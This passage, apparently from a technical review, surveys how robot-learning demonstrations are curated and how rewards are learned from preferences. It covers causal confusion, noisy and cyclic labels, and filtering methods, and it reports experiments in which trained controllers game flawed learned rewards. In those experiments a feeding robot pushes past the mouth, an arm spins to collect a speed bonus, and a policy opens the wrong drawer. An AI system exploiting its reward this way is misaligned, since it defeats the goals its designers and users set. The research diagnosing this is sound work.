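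The method needs robot time for the runs and about as much computation as training the policy, which is a serious obstacle for large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used compressed gradients and an approximate matrix inverse to cut the computation from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours for a policy with billions of parameters. On six real tasks, keeping the two thirds of the demonstrations that the method selected raised average success from 60.0 to 68.0 per cent, though with 25 runs per task a difference of that size could be due to chance. Keeping a random two thirds gave 50.0 per cent, and keeping the two thirds that ranked highest on a quality measure defined by experts gave 47.3 per cent.

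Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, avoid the robot runs by scoring each demonstration on how much it reduces the loss on a few successful held-out demonstrations. Their method beat similarity-based filters by up to 23.2 per cent in simulation and 30.0 per cent on real robots. Half of the training demonstrations in the simulated test were outright failures. Separating those from successes is much easier than ranking checkpoints of one controller, which may explain why validation loss works here after failing so badly at choosing checkpoints.

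Other metrics can be computed without runs or a trained policy. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes a score that requires one Fourier transform per demonstration. Training on data filtered by this score worked better than training on the mixed data. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports that keeping the 50 smoothest of 300 Transport demonstrations improved success by 16 per cent.

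Bedi's audit of seven easily computed metrics gives a reason for caution about using them to filter demonstrations. Smoothness ranked demonstrations in which the operator dropped the object above clean ones. It can identify a hesitant operator, but it misses confident mistakes because they are also smooth. Filtering by smoothness gave 27.3 per cent success, compared with 36.0 without any filter, though the decrease is uncertain with three training runs per condition. The best metric, which compared the path of each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, reached 48.0 per cent, recovering less than half of the loss caused by poor demonstrations.

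### Recoveries that a filter removes

The main objection to filtering is that a recovery looks like a bad demonstration. It is longer and less smooth than a clean run and passes through unusual states. The nearest-neighbour metric that did best in Bedi's test gives low scores to demonstrations that stray from the others, as a recovery must.

Filtering demonstrations by the robot's own results can still remove useful examples of recovery. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) presents a method that trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful runs from states in failed ones. The method then drops demonstrations whose states, on average, look too much like those in failed runs. If a demonstration begins with a fumble and ends in success, the fumble would lower its score, although a controller that fumbles needs such examples to learn how to recover.

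Agia and colleagues built a task in which filtering by quality discarded the behaviour the robot needed. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and placed it in the rest. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which the robot could not see, so that sliding no longer worked. The original controller always slid the bin, so it failed every time. Two filters that included a measure of quality gave lower scores to the pick-and-place demonstrations, which were more varied, and the resulting controllers still relied on sliding. Filtering demonstrations by their effect on success favoured pick-and-place, and the success rate rose to between 84 and 88 per cent.

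This worked because the scored runs used the altered bin. On the original bin, sliding would have succeeded and scored well. A recovery can improve the score only if the runs include the problem it corrects, and that problem may rarely occur in 25 runs. If the controller attempts a recovery but the run still fails, the failure also counts against the demonstrations it learned the recovery from.

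## A reward model with 97 per cent accuracy and a robot that fails its task

A designer without good demonstrations can instead fit a reward model to people's preferences and check its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this method with tens of thousands of comparisons and no labelling mistakes, conditions that few real projects could match. The reward models were accurate on the held-out comparisons, but controllers trained on them did far worse than controllers trained on the true reward.

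### Reaching, feeding and scratching

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the second, a robot brings a spoonful of food particles to a person's mouth, and in the third it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with a reward function written by its developers. Tien and colleagues treated this as the true reward, and hid it from the learner:

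1. Train a reference controller on the true reward.
2. Record 324 runs of this controller, with a share of its actions replaced by random ones. The share ranges from none to all, so the runs range from expert to flailing.
3. Compare every run with every other, which gives 52,326 pairs, and label the run with the higher true reward as preferred.
4. Fit a neural network with two hidden layers to the labels, using the Bradley–Terry model.
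5. Train a new controller for a million steps on the network's reward, and score it with the true reward.

The results are averages over three random seeds.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the reward model | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward, new controller | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward, reference controller | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward, new controller | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
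| True reward, reference controller | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success, new controller | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, reference controller | 83% | 99% | 97% |

Collecting more comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy but did not reliably help the robot. On the reaching task, increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent, but the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success on the feeding task rose from 6 to 60 per cent but remained far below the reference controller's.

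The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Most pairs compare a run with few random actions to one with many, and even a crude reward model can rank those correctly. The test pairs also come from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs.

### Why weak reinforcement learning is not to blame

The learned rewards in the table show that the low true reward comes from a fault in the reward model, rather than from the reinforcement learning failing to find a good controller. On the reaching task, the new controller scores 45.0 on the reward model and the reference controller scores 3.4, so the algorithm succeeded at what it was maximising. A stronger algorithm would have found a controller that scores at least 45.0, and would also have rejected the reference controller. The reward model ranks a controller that fails nine times in ten above one that usually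 succeeds.

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. The model has learned a function that fits the preferences but differs from the one that produced them.

A fourth robot, the half-cheetah, shows the other kind of failure. With 52,326 comparisons, the new controller again did much worse than the reference, but this time the reward model also scored it lower, 191 against 816. Tien and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning and expect more careful tuning to fix it. They attribute the better reward model to the task's simplicity, since the half-cheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

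This comparison requires only a few good runs, scored with the reward model. If the trained controller scores higher than those runs while visibly failing the task, more training will not help.

### Past the mouth and round in circles

The feeding robot's reward model takes as input the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. Consider just one direction, and let $d$ be this difference, negative while the spoon is in front of the mouth and positive once it has gone past. The true reward contains the term $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. But if the spoon stays in front of the mouth in all the recorded runs, then

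$$-|d|=d\quad\text{for every recorded state.}$$

A model that rewards $d$ and a model that rewards $-|d|$ then predict the same probability for every pair, so no number of comparisons between such runs can separate them. The models differ only beyond the mouth. At $d=0.3$, the first gives a reward of +0.3 and the second gives −0.3, so a controller that maximises the first will keep pushing.

The real data were slightly less clean, but the outcome was similar. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward changed with each input along a run. In one direction, the reward's slope stayed positive throughout, when it should have changed sign as the arm passed the head. The robot learned to move into, past and behind the person's head.

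The reaching arm failed because its reward model gave a slight positive weight to the speed of each of its two joints, although the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torque applied. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance plus 0.01 times the speed. If the recorded runs differ by 5 units of speed, the bonus shifts a comparison by 0.05 per step, which will rarely change which run scores higher. An arm that spins at 100 units gains 1 per step, which more than offsets missing the target by 0.2. The trained arm did spin at speeds far outside the recorded data.

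Removing inputs that the preferences do not depend on generally improved performance, but not for feeding, where the misleading input was the distance itself. In an earlier version of the experiments, a linear reward model given only hand-picked features reached 99.7 per cent success at feeding and 90.7 per cent at scratching, from just 2,000 comparisons. But picking those features requires knowing roughly what the reward is, and a designer who knew that would have less need to ask for preferences.

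Scratching went wrong for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool is close to the itch, has moved since the last contact and is not pressing too hard. The reward model had all the inputs it needed to learn this rule, but it failed to do so even with more data or a larger network. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

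### Hidden food and wrong labels

A real robot's sensors will miss some of what people care about. Tien and colleagues simulated this by withholding from the reward model the features describing where the food particles went. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. With those features restored, it succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. The main table reports only 60 per cent, so the feeding results vary a good deal between experiments. A controller trained on the true reward learned to feed the person without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

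*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, had proposed simulated teachers with human failings, such as giving more weight to the end of a clip, skipping pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, or occasionally choosing the wrong clip. Tien and colleagues then tried four types of label error, including random flips of 10 per cent of the labels. Test accuracy stayed high while the controllers got worse.

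One simulated teacher chose between runs with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, so the loss function correctly modelled its errors. The teacher mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. The controller's performance still fell, and it fell further with more data, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. A reward model with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced a worse controller than one with 98.5 per cent accuracy that had been trained on less data.

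This happens partly because a reward model can be close to the true reward in some states and far from it in others. Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the states over which it is computed. For feeding, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the model trained on perfect labels on the recorded runs (0.136 against 0.165). The order was reversed on the states that the controllers visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130), a comparison that requires access to the true reward.

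### Penalising departure from the data

Tien and colleagues found that penalising the controller for leaving the recorded states did not help. They trained a classifier to distinguish recorded states and actions from those met during reinforcement learning. They used its output to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. They tried four strengths of penalty, from 0.01 to 10, and the results were even worse than without it. The classifier was itself a fixed network, so the controller also found behaviour that it misclassified.

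*Goodhart in the Planner* gives a calculation that does not depend on a second network. A planner draws $N$ candidate plans around a cloned controller and chooses among them with a reward model. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation, across the candidates, of the reward model's error. Let $w_i$ be the factor by which the planner raises or lowers the weight of plan $i$ compared with choosing at random. Then the true gain from choosing differs from the predicted gain by at most

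$$\sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(w_i-1)^2},$$

and no smaller bound holds for every possible error. Choosing at random among the best $k$ plans gives $s=\sqrt{N/k-1}$.

Suppose the predicted returns of 256 plans follow a normal distribution. The better half lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, with $s=1$, so choosing from it is certain to help as long as $\sigma_e$ is below 0.8 standard deviations. The single best plan is about 3 standard deviations above the mean, but $s$ is 16, so $\sigma_e$ must stay below about a fifth of a standard deviation to guarantee a gain. A more selective search therefore needs a much more accurate reward model to guarantee an improvement. Once $\sigma_e$ exceeds the standard deviation of the predicted returns, no way of choosing can guarantee one.

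The reward model needs to be accurate on the planner's own candidates, and its accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to that. In a simulated task where an arm opens a drawer, a reward model fitted to 500 synthetic labels ranked 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its predicted returns for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

This suggests testing the reward model on the candidates. *Goodhart in the Planner* uses the true reward to rank the candidates in 100 pairs, counts how often the reward model agrees, and sets the strength of the search accordingly. If the agreement is no better than chance, the planner does not search at all. On the drawer and on a second task, sliding a plate, the arm then succeeded in every run and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned controller's return. The rule prevented failure, but the cloned controller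 alone would have done slightly better on these tasks. On a real robot, a person would have to provide the rankings in place of the true reward.

### Success and failure that rise together

Staying close to the original behaviour does not help if that behaviour already includes a failure that the reward model rewards. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found an example with Robometer, a large reward model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's scores in simulation raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised only the success rate.

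Suppose reinforcement learning maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on the KL divergence from the initial controller $\pi_0$. The best controller then gives each run $\tau$ a probability

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 17 per cent of the initial runs succeed, 14 per cent open the wrong drawer, and 69 per cent achieve nothing. If the reward model scores the first two outcomes equally, and $\beta$ higher than the third, training multiplies the odds of each relative to the third by $e$. Success rises to 30 per cent and wrong drawers to 25 per cent. A stronger penalty makes both increases smaller, but the two outcomes still grow by the same factor.

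Neither of the usual checks would catch this. The success rate goes up during training, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, because most failures are runs in which little happens. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Luo and colleagues then ran the trained controllers on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each type of training. The initial controller opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, those trained on Robometer in 24.2 per cent, and those trained on task completion in 10.0 per cent.

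Because the formula needs only runs of the initial controller, it can give a warning before training starts. On a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement they had picked and did not rise in the other two. They also fixed the problem by re-rendering each run with every object the instruction does not mention back in its original place, and scoring those images instead. In the new images, a robot that opened the wrong drawer appears to have achieved nothing.

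Other recent papers describe similar problems with large reward models. *Position* (2026) argues that these models give too much weight to signs of progress, which merely accompany success in their training data, and too little to bad behaviour. It recommends that developers collect more examples of bad behaviour. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model that picked the successful run in 92.6 to 99.3 per cent of held-out pairs, depending on which run came first. Despite this accuracy, its step-by-step scores worked only about half as well as rewards for reinforcement learning as those of a version trained on comparisons of progress at different moments.

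### Margins and cautious value estimates

When clip 1 is labelled as better, the ordinary preference loss keeps falling as clip 1's predicted reward rises above clip 2's, however large the gap becomes. With few labels, a network can therefore become extremely confident about a difference that appears in only one label.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, limit this difference. They replace a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. Setting the derivative of the new loss to zero gives a best difference of

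$$\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Beyond that point, more confidence increases the loss. This is margin regularisation.

STAR combines it with policy regularisation. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the value of an action, meaning the total future reward it leads to, and tend to overestimate actions they have rarely tried. STAR computes a second, cautious estimate, using only actions that the robot has actually taken, and penalises the controller for straying from the actions that this estimate favours. On a simulated running task, two earlier methods overestimated the value of their controllers by 25 and 32 per cent, and STAR by 7 per cent. Both parts contribute to performance:

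| Task and number of comparisons | Both | No margin | No policy regularisation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (return), 100 | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (success), 100 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into (success), 4,000 | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

These are large gains, but they come from tasks where labels were scarce, and Tien and colleagues' reward models failed even with 52,326 labels. A margin would not have prevented the feeding robot's failure, because it limits how steeply the learned reward can rise with $d$, and even a slight rise in the wrong direction would move the robot past the mouth. Policy regularisation might have helped more, since it discourages actions that are not in the stored data. But it relies on the same learned reward, so once the robot has tried an exploit and stored it, the cautious estimate for that exploit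 will be high too. Bai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and did not include the reaching, feeding or scratching tasks.

### Asking again, and asking better

In the spoon and spinning-arm examples, one label on the new behaviour would have contradicted the reward model. STAR collects such labels throughout training in its main experiments, as Christiano and colleagues' system does.

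The evidence is mixed on whether this is enough. Tien and colleagues compared 10 runs of the latest controller with each other and with the old runs, updated both the reward model and the controller, and repeated this 50 times. By the end, the reward model's test error was very low, but the controllers still performed poorly. *Goodhart in the Planner* reports a better result for the drawer, where labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than any other remedy in the study. With 500 labels on old data, a hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the 500 labels covered the planner's own behaviour, it opened in 8 of 10, and in 10 of 10 when the planner also subtracted a penalty for disagreement among five reward models.

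*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one way fresh comparisons can go wrong. Early in training, a trusted reference controller wins almost every comparison with the new one. The ordinary loss then raises the predicted reward of everything the reference controller does, so the new controller copies it instead of exploring possibly better alternatives. The proposed loss favours lowering the predicted reward of the losing run, and only when the reward model ranked the pair wrongly. It is unclear whether something similar happened in Tien and colleagues' experiment.

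Choosing better questions may also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed small grid worlds with a false clue to the reward. In one, the learner carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves, so in runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, the water is still only at the goal. Their algorithm picks the run whose rank would reveal most about the reward, then places it in a complete ranking of the runs so far. Its average returns were higher than those of three other methods on five of six tasks. On one of those five, it averaged 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Returns improved mainly because fewer training runs settled on the false clue. With five training runs per task, the statistical evidence is modest.

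Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask for a reason with each choice. If the preferred box is always both large and red, the choice alone doesn't show which property matters, but a reason such as "because it picks up the large box" does. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space, and training requires the preference to follow from the part of each run that lies along this direction. When colours and sizes were swapped after training, the reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. Asking for reasons would help with the joint speeds, since nobody would name spinning as a reason. It would help less with the spoon, because "it is closer to the mouth" is consistent with both versions of $d$ on the recorded data.

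### From simulated teachers to people

A formula produced nearly all of the labels so far. Two of the failures should also occur with human labels, because they depend on which runs the data contain. A careful person comparing the same recorded runs would also prefer the spoon nearer the mouth, and could not object to a spoon behind the head because none of the runs show one.

In other respects simulated teachers are a poor guide, because a method can do better or worse with scripted labels than with human ones. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that some methods did better with scripted labels on easy tasks. In a maze, people took into account which way the robot was heading, and the script did not. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports a method that did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. On most of the Atari games that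 Christiano and colleagues tested, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. With human labels the system never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. People also disagree about what they want, which a script with one true reward cannot reproduce.

*Goodhart in the Planner* reports the closest counterpart to Tien and colleagues' result using human preferences. One author compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing their true returns, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs they could decide. The reward model trained on these comparisons had 97 per cent held-out accuracy, the highest in the study. When the planner searched hard using this model, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle.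 The cloned controller that the planner started from opened the drawer every time.

The author had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. To test whether these mattered, the researchers relabelled all 300 pairs with the true reward. The drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs when they used every pair, and in 6 of 10 again when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 that the author couldn't decide, it never opened, even though the remaining labels were correct. A planner has to choose between plans that are nearly alike, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure performance on these comparisons, because it counts only the pairs that somebody could decide.

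This pattern did not hold on the plate-sliding task, where a hard search achieved a higher return with a reward model trained on human labels (1,066) than with one trained on synthetic labels for the same pairs (499). Only two people, both study authors, supplied the human labels.

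## Preferences that no single reward can explain

A preference label may be a mistake, or it may accurately record a preference that no single reward function fits. Random mistakes can be corrected for, but this takes more data and better training. If the preferences themselves conflict, there may be no correct ranking.

### What random mistakes do

Suppose careful people would prefer clip 1 with probability $p$, but each answer has a probability $\varepsilon$ of coming out reversed, whichever clips are on the screen. The share of labels for clip 1 is then $p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, which rearranges to

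$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the clip that careful people prefer still wins most of the labels. The majority gets smaller, however, and so does the difference in reward that the Bradley–Terry model infers from each pair:

| True difference in reward | Inferred with 10% flips | Inferred with 30% flips |
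|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 |

Large differences shrink the most, so the differences no longer add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then with 30 per cent flips, adding the two estimated differences puts A ahead of C by 1.00, while comparing A with C directly gives 0.76. A designer who knows $\varepsilon$ can remove this distortion by including $\varepsilon$ in the predicted probability. Christiano and colleagues do this for $\varepsilon=0.05$ by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since half of all random answers are right.

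Random flips also make labels less informative. When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, finding the better of two closely matched clips with the same certainty takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or about 6 times as many at 30 per cent flips and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

### Three ways to hand over a cup

Suppose a robot can hand someone a cup in three ways, A, B and C. People prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. To match these preferences, a reward function would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

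A designer who doesn't know about the cycle asks 100 questions, 80 of them about A and B:

| Pair | Labels | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 56 for A, 24 for B | A: 66% |
| B or C | 7 for B, 3 for C | B: 42% |
| C or A | 7 for C, 3 for A | C: 42% |

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives each option as many expected wins as it actually had. C won 10 of its 20 comparisons, which puts it exactly midway between A and B. If A leads B by $d$, A's 59 wins require

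$$\frac{80}{1+e^{-d}}+\frac{10}{1+e^{-d/2}}=59,$$

so $d$ is about 0.68. The fit ranks A above C above B, and a controller that maximises this reward will choose A.

The ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs, yet it agrees with 62 of the 100 labels. No predictor could agree with more than 70, since 30 per cent of people dissent on each pair. The average log loss is 0.646, better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. The problem is visible only when the loss is broken down by pair, as the loss on the two rarely asked pairs is 0.776, worse than a coin toss.

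If the designer asks 80 questions about B and C instead, B comes first and C last. With 80 about C and A, C comes first and A last. If each pair gets the same number of questions, all three options score the same. People's preferences are the same in every case, so the choice of questions determines the ranking. An algorithm often chooses the questions. *B-Pref* found that asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked best on a simulated four-legged robot, but its simulated teachers did not have cyclic preferences.

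A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then 67 per cent prefer A to B, 67 per cent prefer B to C, and 67 per cent prefer C to A. But consistent people cannot produce majorities of 70 per cent for all three preferences. Each person agrees with at most two of the three, so the percentages can add up to at most 200, and three majorities of 70 per cent add up to 210. If everyone answered all three questions, majorities that large would require at least one person in ten to give cyclic answers.

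One person's preferences might form a cycle if they choose by counting criteria. Suppose a robot can hand over a cup in three ways. A is the fastest, followed by B and C. B is the smoothest, followed by C and A. C keeps the arm furthest from the person, followed by A and B. Someone who picks whichever option wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *PrefMoE* describes crowdsourced robot data in which annotators contradict each other and also answer the same question differently on different occasions.

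Asking the same question repeatedly helps distinguish cyclic preferences from mistakes. If the true order were A, B, C and people erred 30 per cent of the time, C would beat A in seven or more of ten comparisons only about 1 per cent of the time. When each pair gets a single label, one cycle is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because random errors at that rate produce cycles in 21 per cent of triples. The cyclic population above would produce cycles in 37 per cent, so it takes many triples to distinguish it from random error.

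### People who contradict the benchmark

How often people disagree with a benchmark's reward varies widely. The author who compared drawer clips, as described in the previous section, contradicted the true ranking on only 2.4 per cent of the pairs they could decide. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human labels for Adroit, a simulated hand that has to turn a pen to a target orientation. The labels contradicted the benchmark's reward 60 per cent of the time in one dataset and 55 per cent in the other.

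Yang and colleagues conclude that the labels are "exceptionally noisy". People may well have struggled to judge fast finger movements, but guesses would contradict the reward only about half the time. Among 100 guesses, the probability of 55 or more contradictions is 18 per cent, and the probability of 60 or more is 3 per cent. Guessing could therefore easily produce 55 contradictions, but 60 would be harder to explain without a systematic cause, such as people misunderstanding the instructions.

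Alternatively, people may have judged something that the benchmark doesn't reward. The benchmark adds up a formula over every step, but a person might care more about whether the hand looks in control of the pen, or how the clip ends. If so, the labels could be accurate, and the 60 per cent would measure how far the formula is from what people want.

The trained controllers' results are inconclusive. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets by the benchmark's own measure, which is surprisingly high for a controller trained on labels that mostly contradict that measure. But the labels may have had little influence, because the method first learns a general representation of behaviour from unlabelled recordings, then uses the labels to select a direction within it. On the four-legged robot, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10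 per cent. Offline algorithms that stay close to recorded behaviour can also do well with a wrong reward, which is why Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests on other benchmarks.

To support their own reading, they randomly flipped labels for the four-legged robot. As the share of flips approached 50 per cent, every preference-based method performed worse. This shows the effect of random flips, but not that the pen labels contain any. A more direct test would be to show people the disputed pairs again. If they gave the same answers and could explain them, carelessness would be an unlikely cause.

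Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, had five students with no background in robotics, who knew only the goal, teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels. If the disagreements had been random, the formula above suggests that 100 labels on closely matched clips would have been as informative as about four correct ones. It seems more likely that the students mostly agreed with the experts where the difference was obvious and disagreed where it was slight.

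### Filters for random errors

Researchers usually test protection against wrong labels with simulated teachers such as those in *B-Pref*. The basic one prefers a clip with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $r$ is the benchmark's reward and $H$ the length of the clip. A small $\beta$ makes the teacher erratic, and a $\gamma$ below 1 puts more weight on the end of the clip.

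*B-Pref* (2021) tested two algorithms, including PEBBLE, the basis for much later work. Both did well with correct labels but often poorly with wrong ones. On a four-legged robot, teachers that declared ties or skipped some pairs were more useful than one that always named the correct winner. Every teacher used the same reward, so any disagreement with it was an error by construction.

RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues used for the backflips, tries to remove such errors during training. It assumes that the labels reflect one true reward and that the mistakes are random. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label to which the reward model assigns a very low probability is probably wrong. RIME leaves out labels whose loss exceeds a threshold that changes during training. If the reward model gives a label a probability below 0.001, RIME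 reverses the label and trains on the reversed one. RIME also first trains the reward model to reward exploration, because an untrained model would be poor at identifying wrong labels.

The table shows the results on two walking robots (returns) and a robot arm that has to press a button (success rates), with random flips:

| Task and number of labels | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 30% flips, twice the labels | PEBBLE, 30% flips, twice the labels |
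|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% | 22.0% |

RIME is much better than PEBBLE in the last two columns, but its performance falls sharply at 30 per cent flips unless it gets more labels. Cheng and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which STAR uses, but it made almost no difference on Walker (425 against 431 for plain PEBBLE).

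A filter can do harm if the preferences form a cycle. In the cup example, the fitted reward finds the 24 labels for B over A least likely. Next come the 14 *majority* labels on the other two pairs. A filter strict enough to discard all 38 would leave 62 labels that agree perfectly with the ranking A, C, B. The reward model's accuracy would rise to 100 per cent, and the cycle would have disappeared from the data. (RIME's actual thresholds might not be strict enough to do this.)

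*PrefMoE* reports a milder version of the problem. It adapts RIME to fixed sets of human labels and compares it with a similar reward model without filtering. On simulated running and walking, filtering raised the average score from 60.7 to 67.3. On robot-arm tasks it made almost no difference (62.5 against 62.7 per cent success), possibly because many of the suspect labels reflected real ambiguity, so discarding them only reduced the training data.

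### Errors that follow a pattern

People are more likely to confuse two clips that look alike than two that look very different. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on several kinds of error that depend on the clips. These are its average returns when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong:

| Which labels were wrong | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
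|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that differ in motor torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model could barely separate | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips that it could barely separate | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors did more damage than random ones on the half-cheetah and the quadruped, but not on Walker. With 40 per cent errors on the half-cheetah, RIME scored 309 when the errors were random, but almost nothing when they fell on similar clips that the reward model could barely separate. Each average comes from five runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

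Errors can escape the filter when the reward model is uncertain about a pair. If it gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a wrong label has the same loss as a right one, 0.69, which is far below the 6.9 at which RIME reverses a label. The same reasoning may explain some of the good results on Walker, since errors tied to high torque have a pattern that the reward model can learn to recognise.

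Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE and two other algorithms that do not try to remove errors. RIME did not come first in 94 per cent of the settings on the half-cheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on the quadruped. RIME was the only filtering method in the study, so the results do not show that other filtering methods share this weakness.

The kind of error can matter more than the error rate. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a small vision-language model compared images of a cart-pole and mislabelled 45.8 per cent of the pairs. A controller trained on these labels scored −201, while one trained on labels randomly flipped at the same rate scored −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the model's errors were on pairs in which the pole was at a similar angle, so the reward still penalised a large lean. On a harder task, in which an arm moves a ball into a goal, neither the models'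 labels nor random flips at the same rate produced a successful controller.

### Keeping every reward that might be right

Filtering requires a decision about each label. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only a limit on how many labels in a batch could be false. Its algorithm starts with every reward function that a network can represent. Taken one at a time, each label would rule out the functions that score the losing clip higher, so one false label would permanently rule out the true reward. The algorithm therefore considers the labels in a batch together. If at most 30 per cent of ten labels are false, it keeps any reward function that agrees with at least seven.

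The true reward then always survives if one exists, the network can represent it and no batch exceeds the cap. The false labels need not be random. In simulation, with 30 per cent of labels false, the controller's return on Walker was 417, compared with 277 for a baseline built on PEBBLE's reward learning and 473 for a controller that used the true reward. With correct labels, the two learning methods performed about equally well.

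Xie and colleagues used simulated labels and set the cap to the true error rate, which a real designer would have to guess. Guessing somewhat too high did little harm in their tests. With 20 per cent false labels, a cap of 30 per cent worked about as well as one of 20, although they expect higher caps to need more questions in general. Guessing too low is more serious because it can rule out the true reward. If each label independently has a 30 per cent chance of being false, a batch of ten contains more than three false labels 35 per cent of the time. The chance that the true reward remains after ten such batches is about 1 per cent. Larger batches would bring the share of false labels closer to the average, but only if errors are independent.

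When preferences are cyclic, no true reward exists for the method to keep. In the cup example, no ranking without ties agrees with more than 66 of the 100 labels, so a 30 per cent cap on disagreement would reject every such ranking. This would at least warn the designer that something is wrong. Raising the cap to 34 per cent would admit both A, B, C and C, A, B, even though one ranks C best and the other ranks it worst.

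### Several rewards for several groups

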